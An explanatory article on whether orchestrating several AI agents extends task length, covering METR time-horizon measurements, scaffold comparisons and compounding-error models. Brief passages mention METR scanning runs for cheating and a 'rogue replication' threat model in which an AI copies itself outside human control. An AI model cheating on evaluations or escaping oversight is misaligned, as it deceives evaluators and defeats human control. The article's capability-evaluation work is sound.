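# Whether hierarchical agent orchestration extends the length of tasks AI systems can complete

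## What makes a task long, and how agents are organised to do it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It acts through tools such as a command line or a web browser, gets the results and acts again. The software that provides the model's tools, memory and control loop is called the scaffold, though some engineers call it the harness. A developer can run one agent alone or many on the same goal. Orchestration means dividing one goal among several agents and combining their work. It is hierarchical when some agents assign work to others and receive their reports.

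Whether such systems complete longer tasks than the same model working alone affects how far anyone can trust tests of AI capabilities. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, note that many leading developers have committed to choosing safety precautions based on what their models can measurably do. If a test runs one agent, but a few dozen copies of the same model can together finish a project that a single copy cannot, then the test understates what people could use the model to do, and the precautions may come too late. An observer can just as easily overestimate a group of agents, because many agents working for a week produce a great deal, and the quantity can look like a new ability when each agent did only what it could already do alone.

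Telling these cases apart requires a measure of task length. Kwa and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, developed the best-known one.

### How METR measures the length of a task

METR expresses an agent's ability as a time horizon, the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. Producing a time horizon requires a lot of human work before any model is run.

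METR has people do the tasks first, and defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. The original suite had 170 tasks, most from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Choosing the shell script from a list of four file names takes a person three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies with custom graphics-processor code takes eight hours. Skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. METR's researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no such timings.

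Each agent then attempts the same tasks, about eight times per task in the original study and six in METR's current procedure. Every run counts as a success or a failure. If a task gives a graded score, a run succeeds when it reaches a threshold that METR sets to represent human performance.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns task length into a probability of success:

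p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the task's length in human time and h is the agent's 50% horizon. When t equals h the exponent is zero and p is one half, which is why h can be read straight off the curve. The slope b fixes how fast success falls as tasks get longer, and the fit gives each agent its own value. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a b of about 0.6: for p to reach 0.8, b(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39, so the task must be 2.3 halvings shorter than h. For an agent with a two-hour horizon the curve then gives these values:

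| Length of task for a human expert | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

Success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer, so an agent with a two-hour horizon will sometimes finish a day's work. A single success on a long task is therefore weak evidence of a long horizon.

The same slope means that the horizon shrinks sharply as the required reliability rises. The formula puts the 99% horizon about 200 times below the 50% horizon, or some 36 seconds for the agent in the table, but this figure should not be taken literally. In a later note on the limits of its method, METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 very different tasks in each band of length, with well under 1% of them faulty. Even the 80% horizon is read off a fitted curve rather than measured separately. The curve has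 only two parameters, so improving on very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

A model that succeeds on 50% of tasks of a given length may still succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Adding agents, for example by running ten copies and keeping the best answer, can help on the tasks with mixed results. On tasks where every attempt fails, more attempts of the same kind will probably fail too, and only a different approach can help much.

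### Task length, run time and volume of output

METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks in human time, not how long an agent can keep working. The time an AI system itself spends working is its run time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task with a human length of eight hours may need much less run time. A system can also run for a week without doing anything that would have taken an expert more than an hour.

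A third quantity is volume of output, such as lines of code, pages or problems solved, which people often use because it is easy to count. METR regards solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task. It reserves the word "task" for a coherent, self-contained unit of work that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who knows what was tried before.

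The definition excludes work that splits easily, which is the work that many agents do well. A hundred agents that translate a hundred unrelated manuals save a great deal of labour but complete no long task. Whether a task splits "trivially" can depend on who divides it. A beginner may see a web browser as one indivisible thing, while an experienced engineer sees a dozen components with known boundaries. If a system of agents finds those boundaries itself and makes the finished parts fit, it has done something that its workers could not do separately. If a person supplied the list of parts and a test for each, the agents may have completed a long series of shorter tasks instead. It therefore matters who divided the work and who supplied the checks, since small steps that a program can check [change the odds of failure](#).

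METR also describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace. Ten engineers who work for a month do ten months of labour, but at most one month of serial labour, so an estimate that a piece of software "would have taken a team years" does not convert into a horizon. The measure also begins to fail for tasks that last months or years, because every METR task is self-contained, whereas most human projects of that length require collaboration. METR concedes that it has no right answer to what a three-year horizon would mean.

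### Where the measurements stand

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues put the 50% horizon of o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, at about 110 minutes. They found that the horizon of leading models had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026 METR replaced the task suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. On the new suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days.

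Models soon improved so much that they failed few of the tasks in METR's suite. METR needs enough failures to estimate the task length at which an agent fails half the time. In May 2026, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

In METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities relevant to AI research, using much longer tasks than before and some more open-ended ones. Drawing on coverage by The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is about 22 times o3's horizon of 110 minutes, but the ratio is rough because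 the tasks changed.

Results on judgment were weaker. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The article also gives METR's own grading, which sounds milder. METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

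An arrangement of agents that doubled a model's horizon would equal about three and a half months of ordinary progress on the trend. That gain would be useful but easy to confuse with the effect of a better model, so a fair comparison has to keep the model the same. Horizon estimates also have wide error bars, historically a factor of about two in each direction. Testing on the same tasks reduces the uncertainty in the comparison somewhat, because an unusually hard suite lowers both scores.

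Two re-analyses from late 2026 tested how robust METR's time horizon estimates are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human timings and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the timings as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. The fitted curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to straight outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A claim that a scaffold "doubles the horizon" is hard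 to interpret without knowing the starting horizon.

The horizon also depends on the kind of work and on whose completion times METR uses to measure task length. For computer tasks that rely on vision, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Kwa and colleagues also tested agents on repairs to METR's own code. Outside contractors took five to 18 times as long on these repairs as the code's maintainers, and the agents' success matched what the contractors' times would predict. An eight-hour task in METR's sense is one that takes a capable newcomer eight hours.

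The figures drop sharply on everyday professional work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with data on real work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times that inside Google. Naam derived the estimates from a general index of capabilities, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. At the research group Epoch AI, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the organisation's work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. An orchestrated system that does well on tasks a program can check may not do well on tasks only a person can judge.

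A model's horizon also depends on how the model is run. METR uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold for each model, then runs the full suite with limits on time and tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. The scaffolds it chooses range from a simple loop called ReAct to commercial coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and METR (2026) has compared the simple and elaborate kinds directly.

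### From a single loop to a hierarchy

Suppose a town wants a website that plans journeys on its buses. The site needs a program to read the bus company's timetable files, another to find the quickest route, and a page where passengers enter their stops. When a bus at the end of Friday's service leaves at ten past midnight on Saturday, the timetable files give its departure as 24:10 to keep it with Friday's buses. Every part of the site has to follow that convention, or the last buses of the night disappear from the results.

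In the simplest arrangement, one agent does all of this in a single loop. It writes the timetable reader, runs it, corrects it and moves on. Everything it has read and done so far is kept in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once, which fills up on a long job. A common remedy is compaction, in which the scaffold replaces the earlier part of the run with a summary and the agent continues from there.

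Suppose the summary records that the timetable reader works but leaves out the 24:10 convention. Some hours later, the agent writes the route finder, assumes that no hour is higher than 23, and loses the night buses. This failure is called context loss, and it happens when the scaffold drops information, a summary garbles it, or it is buried in the window. In the buried case, the convention is still in the window among two hundred pages of test results, but the agent does not use it.

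Plan drift is a gradual departure from the original goal or plan. For example, an agent building a site for finding buses might improve the site's crude map, then add a choice of colours, then start on train timetables. Each step follows reasonably from the one before, but users still cannot find a bus. Context loss can cause drift, for instance when a summary preserves the latest activity better than the original request. But an agent can also drift when the request is still in its context. Better notes will not fix that, so something has to compare the work with the goal.

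It is harder to say how often either failure stops an agent. Kwa and colleagues sorted 63 failed runs by two older OpenAI models, a version of GPT-4 and the later o1. GPT-4 most often failed by repeating actions that had already failed (12 of 31 runs). o1 did this in only two of its 32 runs, and most often failed by giving up too early (16 runs). Their categories did not include context loss or plan drift, and they put only one run of each model under "other". The tasks were mostly short by present standards, so these results are weak evidence about runs that last for days.

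The first defence is shared memory, meaning files, notes or a code repository through which agents, or successive sessions of one agent, pass on what they have learned. The lone agent could write the midnight rule into a file and reread it after each compaction. Several agents can also share such files. For example, three agents of equal rank can work from one repository and one list of open jobs. Each takes a job, finishes it, records what it learned and takes another. Each starts with a fresh context window, and the work goes faster. But no agent is in charge, so two may discover the midnight problem on the same afternoon and solve it in incompatible ways. A verifier, meaning a test, program or agent that judges whether work is correct, helps catch such conflicts. A script that compares a hundred journeys with the printed timetable will expose this one, whichever agent caused it.

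In a hierarchy, a planner agent coordinates the work by dividing the goal and assigning the parts to workers, and it usually does none of the work itself. For the bus site, it would assign the reader, the route finder and the page to three workers and include the midnight rule in each assignment. A worker that another agent starts during a run is also called a subagent. The planner's window holds the goal and the workers' reports instead of thousands of lines of code, so it fills more slowly and the planner can detect drift more easily. The weak point is the information passed between the planner and the workers. A worker has only its assignment and whatever it reads in the shared files. If the planner has no information about night buses, and the worker that discovers them leaves them out of its report, the other two workers will build the site without them.

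Planning can also be recursive, with one planner handing a whole area to another, which divides it again. A site for one town would not need this, but on a site covering every bus company in a country, a single planner could not keep up with the reports, so a planner for each region would make sense. Each level then passes a summary to the one above, much as compaction summarises earlier work within a single run, and each summary could omit the rule about 24:10.

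All of these arrangements work best on the bus site because its parts are nearly independent once everyone knows the midnight rule. METR's debugging example is much harder to divide, since whoever makes the tenth repair needs to know what the first nine revealed. A hierarchy also uses more computation than one agent, often several times more. When it succeeds where a single agent failed, the division of labour may be the reason, or the single agent may only have needed the same amount of computation.

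## METR's comparison of simple and elaborate scaffolds

METR makes most of its time-horizon measurements with two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. Sceptics point out that the published horizons would be too low if the same models completed much longer tasks in Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI have put a great deal of engineering into. In a note of 13 February 2026, METR tested this by keeping the model the same and changing the scaffold, and found no clear gain from either tool.

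### The four scaffolds

Suppose an agent has to find out why a bus website's timetable reader crashes on Friday's late buses. In ReAct, the model runs the timetable reader, gets an error message, and uses it to choose its next action. It keeps acting and reading the results until it submits an answer.

Triframe consults several subagents before every action. An advisor suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions, and several raters compare the proposals. One actor might propose printing the faulty line of the file, while another proposes rewriting the code that reads the file. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated proposal. Because the subagents all work on the same next step, Triframe doesn't divide the job among them.

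Codex is a single loop like ReAct, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code's main agent also works in a simple loop, but it can start subagents to search a codebase or plan the next steps. It might send one to find all the code that handles departure times, and get back a short list instead of reading forty files itself. Both products give the model much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds do, including one to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Each company has also tuned its product to its own models, whereas METR has not specially optimised ReAct or Triframe for any company's models.

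METR had already measured time horizons for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in ReAct and OpenAI's GPT-5 in Triframe. It then measured Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, using its new task suite. For each model, one scaffold has subagents and the other is a plain loop. The scaffold with subagents is the commercial product for Opus 4.5 (Claude Code) but METR's own for GPT-5 (Triframe).

METR tried to be fair to the products by adding messages that told the agent how many tokens it had left and by retrying requests that timed out. When a product did much worse than METR's own scaffold on a task, a researcher read the transcripts to look for technical faults. Some failures were correct answers that the scoring program had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks, and METR rescored them. METR also scanned every run for cheating and reviewed the suspicious ones by hand.

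### How close the results were

METR compared the horizons by bootstrapping, a standard way to estimate how much a result depends on which tasks happened to be sampled. The analyst draws results at random from those already collected, putting each one back before drawing the next, until the new set, called a bootstrap sample, is as large as the original. Some tasks appear in it two or three times and others not at all. The analyst then recalculates both horizons from the new set, notes which scaffold has the longer one, and repeats the procedure many times. If a scaffold's whole lead came from two tasks out of 228, for instance, about 13% of the samples would contain neither task, and in those the lead would disappear.

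Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. GPT-5 had a longer horizon in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%, and a longer one in Triframe in nearly all the rest. Neither difference is significant by the usual convention, which requires one scaffold to have the longer horizon in at least 97.5% of the samples. If two scaffolds were equally good, a split at least as uneven as GPT-5's would occur in one direction or the other nearly 30% of the time.

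METR's measurements are imprecise enough that a fairly large difference between scaffolds could fail to reach statistical significance. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model of late 2025, METR estimated a horizon of two hours and 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, or a factor of 2.16 in each direction. Two independent estimates with errors of this size would have to differ by a factor of about three (2.16 to the power √2) to meet the usual standard for significance. The required difference is smaller here because the scaffolds ran on the same tasks, but a scaffold that lengthened the horizon by a third or a half could easily have gone undetected. METR concludes only that the choice of scaffold "doesn't make a huge difference" for these two models.

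In earlier, less formal tests, METR also saw no major improvements from running Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, two older Anthropic models, in Claude Code, or GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex, which brings the total to five models from two companies. The best scaffold may depend on the model. In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct than in Triframe, and GPT-5 the reverse. If this holds up, Triframe's committee helps GPT-5 and hinders Opus 4.5, and no single figure for the gain from adding agents applies across models, even on one set of tasks.

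### Token budgets and a poor plan

An elaborate scaffold may need more tokens, because subagents and long instructions use them up. METR at first gave each model the same budget in both scaffolds, 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. It then plotted how each agent's score rose with the tokens used, counting every run still unfinished at a given point as a failure. A curve that levels off suggests the agent had enough tokens, while a sudden rise at the end suggests it rushed to submit work as the budget ran out.

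The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code did not level off as clearly as METR wanted, so METR measured the time horizon again with 32 million tokens. The preliminary result was almost the same, so a shortage of tokens is unlikely to explain why Claude Code did not outperform simpler scaffolding.

There are other possible explanations in the transcripts. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code drew up a four-step plan and found only at the fourth step that its solution was not very good. It submitted the solution anyway instead of going back to try another approach. METR suspects that the model has a strong tendency to tick items off a list and an aversion to unticking them. A to-do list can prevent plan drift, but here the agent followed a bad plan. A separate planner might have the same trouble if its workers report only that each step is finished.

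Another task allowed a limited number of queries to a function. In several runs, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code used most of them in an automated script that did not print the results, so it learned nothing from them. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering further help, although no user was present. METR thinks the lack of dialogue may have made the situation unlike those the model was trained for. It also expects that small changes, such as instructions not to give up early, would moderately improve both products' performance.

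### What the comparison leaves open

None of the four scaffolds is a full hierarchy. In Claude Code, the main agent, unlike a planner, does the work itself and can call subagents. METR does not report how often Opus 4.5 started a subagent. If it rarely did, the comparison was mostly between two single-agent loops with different instructions.

The suite also has few tasks that take people eight hours or more. Division of labour and shared memory should help most on jobs too large for one agent to keep track of, so they had little chance to help here. The result is therefore much less informative about work that takes a person weeks than about work that takes minutes or hours.

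METR tested Codex with the general model GPT-5 but not with GPT-5-Codex, a version OpenAI made for coding. METR considers it plausible that GPT-5-Codex uses Codex much better than GPT-5 does, but doubts that the horizon would more than double. A smaller gain could still be noticeable to many users.

People normally use both products interactively, checking and correcting the work, but METR's tasks allow no human input. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study that randomly assigned participants to work with one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that gives a model extra training. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight. Because the pilot varied the model, it does not measure how much a scaffold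 adds when a person is steering. A study that used the same design but varied the scaffold instead would measure that.

Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 date from 2025, and newer models may be better at delegating. METR wrote in February that it expected to keep measuring the difference as models came out, but it does not appear to have published another such comparison, either on 2026 models or on tasks that take people several days.

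The closest later work comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, and varies the token budget more than the arrangement of agents. AISI raised the budget step by step and recorded how success changed. It distinguishes serial use of tokens, which lets one agent run longer, from parallel use, which allows several attempts and raises the chance that at least one succeeds. For example, 32 million tokens could go to one long run or to four runs of 8 million each. The long run helps if the agent was still making progress when a shorter run ended, while the four short runs help if success depends partly on luck and a verifier can pick out the good attempt.

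*Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* applies this approach to up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. The experiments combine larger budgets with compaction and repeated submissions, simple additions that need no planner. According to the technology news site The Decoder, AISI found that success rates rose by up to 25 percent and that newer models benefited disproportionately. Agents also needed more tokens for tasks that would take a human expert longer. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first and leads to an underestimate of the time horizon.

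AISI's findings on larger budgets are relevant to METR's rerun, in which four times the tokens made almost no difference to Opus 4.5's performance. In cybersecurity work with the firm Irregular, AISI found that until recently extra budget rarely changed results, because many models lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long runs. Since November 2025, models have begun to make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. Developers use orchestration to correct much the same weaknesses that limited earlier models. If newer models have partly overcome them, a single agent with a large budget is a stronger alternative to a team of agents than it used to be.

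*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes software for analysing long evaluations, including ones with complex networks of agents. The paper demonstrates the software on an evaluation of AI research that produced almost 13 million tokens, with subagents doing part of the work. The agents concentrated on operational work and on writing the manuscript, and the analysis showed little sustained effort to generate hypotheses. The demonstration had no single-agent run for comparison, but it suggests that agents can delegate a great deal of work and still neglect the most important part of the job.

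### Whether the model or the scaffold sets the limit

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks, seems to contradict METR's result. Chen, Wang and Qu describe it as a recurring finding that the scaffold often limits agents more than the model does. They write that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold.

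Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of actions it requires, while METR uses the time it takes a person. A scaffold that keeps an agent going for 500 actions instead of 100 lengthens the horizon by Chen and colleagues' definition, even if a person could do the task in an hour. They also define scaffolds broadly, including the basic control loop, tools, memory and error recovery. Removing any of these would severely limit a model, but the scaffolds METR compared already had a working loop and adequate tools.

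The survey gives stronger evidence that a poor scaffold can hold a model back than that an elaborate one helps it complete longer tasks. On memory, Chen and colleagues cite work on a system called ACON that found generic summaries discard details needed later in a run. This is how the bus site's midnight rule was lost, and a better summary would fix the problem. One of their main examples on planning is Plan-and-Act, whose separate planner and executor recovered much of the lost performance on long web-navigation tasks. But its developers trained the planner for the purpose, so the gain does not come from putting an unchanged model into a better scaffold.

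Other studies in the survey provide evidence against elaborate designs. One found that scaffolds that break tasks down more aggressively are not always better, because the guidance for a step may not match what the work requires. Another compared planning a whole job in advance, and replanning when needed, with reasoning afresh before every action. On well-defined data tasks, the two approaches were equally accurate. Planning in advance used between a third and half as many tokens, but it did not increase the length of task completed.

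Chen and colleagues list how to divide credit between model and scaffold as one of the field's most important open measurement problems, which is hard to reconcile with their stronger statement. Their collection also under-represents industrial tools described only in blog posts or technical reports, including much of the engineering behind products like Claude Code. METR's test covers few models and few long tasks, but it holds the model fixed and measures task length directly, so it deserves more weight on the narrow point.

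The differences in the February results are much smaller than the changes from one model to the next. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the second figure literally, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even so, METR has found no change of scaffold that increases the horizon by nearly as much.

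Engineers who use these tools every day object more broadly that METR's figures describe a single model in a light scaffold, working in an unfamiliar codebase with limited internet access. A skilled user combines several models with different strengths, organises the code so that agents can navigate it, and lets them look up what they need. Most people would also work more slowly under METR's conditions.

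The objection is a good reason not to treat METR's horizon as the upper limit of what current AI can do. It is weaker as an argument for orchestration, because it involves changing the models, the available information and the amount of human preparation all at once. An engineer who spends a week preparing a codebase has done part of the task. METR isolated only one element, by replacing its own scaffold with a commercial product, and did not find the expected gain. The strongest support for the objection comes from large projects, such as a web browser or a C compiler, on which agents did better than their measured horizons would suggest. Cotra describes these projects as very well specified, and judging how much the specifications and tests contributed requires examining each case.

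### Choosing a scaffold for a safety evaluation

Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for getting the best performance out of a model. It matters for safety because a model that does badly in a poorly designed scaffold may do much better for a more patient user. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, the METR researcher explains that METR concentrates on software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research partly because the catastrophic risks it worries about most depend on those skills. Underestimating a model's abilities in these areas is more dangerous than underestimating its creative writing, for example.

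METR chooses each model's scaffold using practice tasks that it keeps separate from the test set. If an evaluator instead tried five equally good scaffolds on the test tasks and published the best score, that score would be highest only by luck, and the published horizon would be too long. After the test runs, METR checks for cheating and for signs that the agent needed more tokens. AISI published a structured protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025.

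This procedure finds a good scaffold among those the evaluator tries, but a better one may exist. A single-agent horizon is therefore closer to a lower bound on what a model can do than to an upper bound, and it also depends on the budget. For this reason, METR (2026), in a July note on metrics of model ability, treats performance as a curve that rises with money, time or tokens spent. METR generally draws the curve for agents as flattening sooner than the one for people, but says this could change. If it does, a horizon measured at one budget will be less and less informative about what a determined, well-funded user could achieve.

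A horizon can still support a judgement that a model is safe if it falls far enough below the level of concern. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement with respect to the automation of AI research and "rogue replication", in which an AI system copies itself and operates outside human control. METR based this judgement on the horizon and the absence of risk-critical changes to the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it could do in the world.

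Suppose a safety policy set its threshold at tasks of 40 hours. The top of METR's range for that model was 350 minutes (just under six hours), so a better arrangement of agents would have had to multiply even that figure by about seven. Nothing in METR's scaffold tests suggests a gain that large. For a model with a horizon of 30 hours, a gain of one third would be enough, and the February comparison could have missed a gain of that size.

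Recent models leave little or no such margin. The interval for Opus 4.6 included 40 hours even without a planner or a second agent. Choices unrelated to agents can also move a model across a threshold. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. Estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on the January suite, so an evaluator could not use it to show that a strong model falls short of a 40-hour threshold, whatever scaffold the model ran in.

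METR has responded partly with longer tasks and partly by looking at what models do inside the companies that build them. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access to evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Such evidence can cover the scaffolds and teams of agents that staff actually use, which a standard test cannot. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the assessment.

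## Splitting a task into small checked steps: the million-step puzzle

If an agent does each step correctly with probability p and never repairs a mistake, it completes s steps with probability pˢ. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. Researchers call this compounding error, and it is the simplest explanation of why a model that does short tasks well fails at long ones.

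The formula also shows that a small gain in accuracy per step lets an agent complete much longer tasks, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out. The agent has a 50% chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln p steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. A system that catches and corrects nine errors in ten can therefore complete about ten times as many steps with the same model. A planner that only assigns the same steps to different workers does not change p.

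### Ord's half-life model

METR measures tasks in human time, not steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the idea of compounding error to METR's data by assuming that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. The success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with an eight-hour horizon would finish 25% of 16-hour tasks and 12.5% of 24-hour tasks. Ord found that this one-parameter curve fitted the 2025 data about as well as METR's two-parameter curve. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can fail the whole task, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

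If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon must be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough to 0.32, given the noise.

Opus 4.6 is much further from the prediction. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake that had made its fitted curves slightly too shallow. The corrected horizons for Opus 4.6 were 11 hours and 59 minutes at 50% and about one hour and ten minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.10. The ratio is sensitive to a few odd failures on very easy tasks, because they flatten the whole curve. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the horizons became nine hours and a little over two hours, and the ratio rose to more than 0.2. Adjusting instead for noise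 in the human timings gives about 0.17, which is also well below 0.32.

The two curves disagree most about long tasks. For an agent with an eight-hour horizon, and the slope b = 0.6 that is typical of METR's fits, they predict the following success rates:

| Length of task for a human expert | Half-life model | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 96% | 92% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 77% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
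| 16 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 32 hours | 6% | 23% |

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the constant failure rate and accepted a finding by the researcher Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate rise or fall as a task goes on, and found that it fell for every model. The rate fell even faster for people, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

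If an agent's failure rate falls as it works, that would weaken the case for orchestration. Splitting a long job among new agents would put every part of it in the early stage, when failure is most likely.

The data do not support that conclusion, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of two hours on half of all tasks and 50 hours on the other half, and its failure rate never changes during a task. It would succeed on 48% of eight-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks, a much smaller drop than a single half-life would produce. At eight hours it fails nearly all the hard tasks, so most of its successes are on easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that any METR-style curve that is shallow enough (b no greater than about 0.69) could come from a mixture of tasks with constant failure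 rates. The same curve could even come from tasks on which the failure rate rises as the agent works.

Repeated runs of the same task provide a better test. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a two-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a four-hour task of the same difficulty per hour. If agents succeed in both two-hour runs more often than in one four-hour run, the failure rate probably rises during a task. Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no model whose failure rate clearly fell. The rate appeared to rise for the five strongest models in METR's original data. Most of the strongest models in the newer data showed the same pattern, but none showed it clearly when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people. The test also assumes that long tasks are no harder per hour than short ones, which nobody has established. The horizon data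 are therefore only weak evidence that fresh workers have an advantage, and no good evidence that they have a disadvantage.

### Splitting a 16-hour task, with and without checks

Suppose the agent in the table, with its eight-hour horizon, has to do a task that would take a person 16 hours. On METR's curve, it succeeds 35% of the time. If a planner divides the task into eight independent two-hour parts, the agent does each part correctly 77% of the time, but the project needs all eight, and 0.77 to the eighth power is only 12%. Under the half-life model, each part succeeds 84% of the time and all eight succeed 25% of the time, the same rate as for the undivided task, so splitting doesn't help on either curve.

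A perfect verifier accepts every correct part and rejects every faulty one. With such a verifier and up to three independent tries at each part, the chance that all three fail is 0.23 cubed, or about 1.2%. Each part would then succeed almost 99% of the time, and the whole project about 90% of the time.

The agent can also attempt the whole 16-hour task up to three times without splitting it, with the verifier checking each finished attempt. At least one attempt then succeeds 73% of the time.

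| Arrangement | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| Whole task, one try | 35% |
| Eight parts, one try each | 12% |
| Whole task, up to three checked tries | 73% |
| Eight parts, up to three checked tries each | 90% |

The gain comes from checking, and splitting the task makes the checks more efficient. The agent loses two hours of work (in human time) when the verifier finds a mistake at the end of a part, and 16 when it finds one at the end of the whole task. If the agent stops as soon as an attempt passes, the undivided task takes about 33 hours of work on average, and the divided one about 21.

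The figure of 12% for unchecked parts is probably too pessimistic. It is calculated as if the parts were a random draw of two-hour tasks, but parts of the same project tend to be easy or hard together. An agent that works on the whole project can also go back and fix a mistake it made in the third hour, while a worker that has finished and reported cannot.

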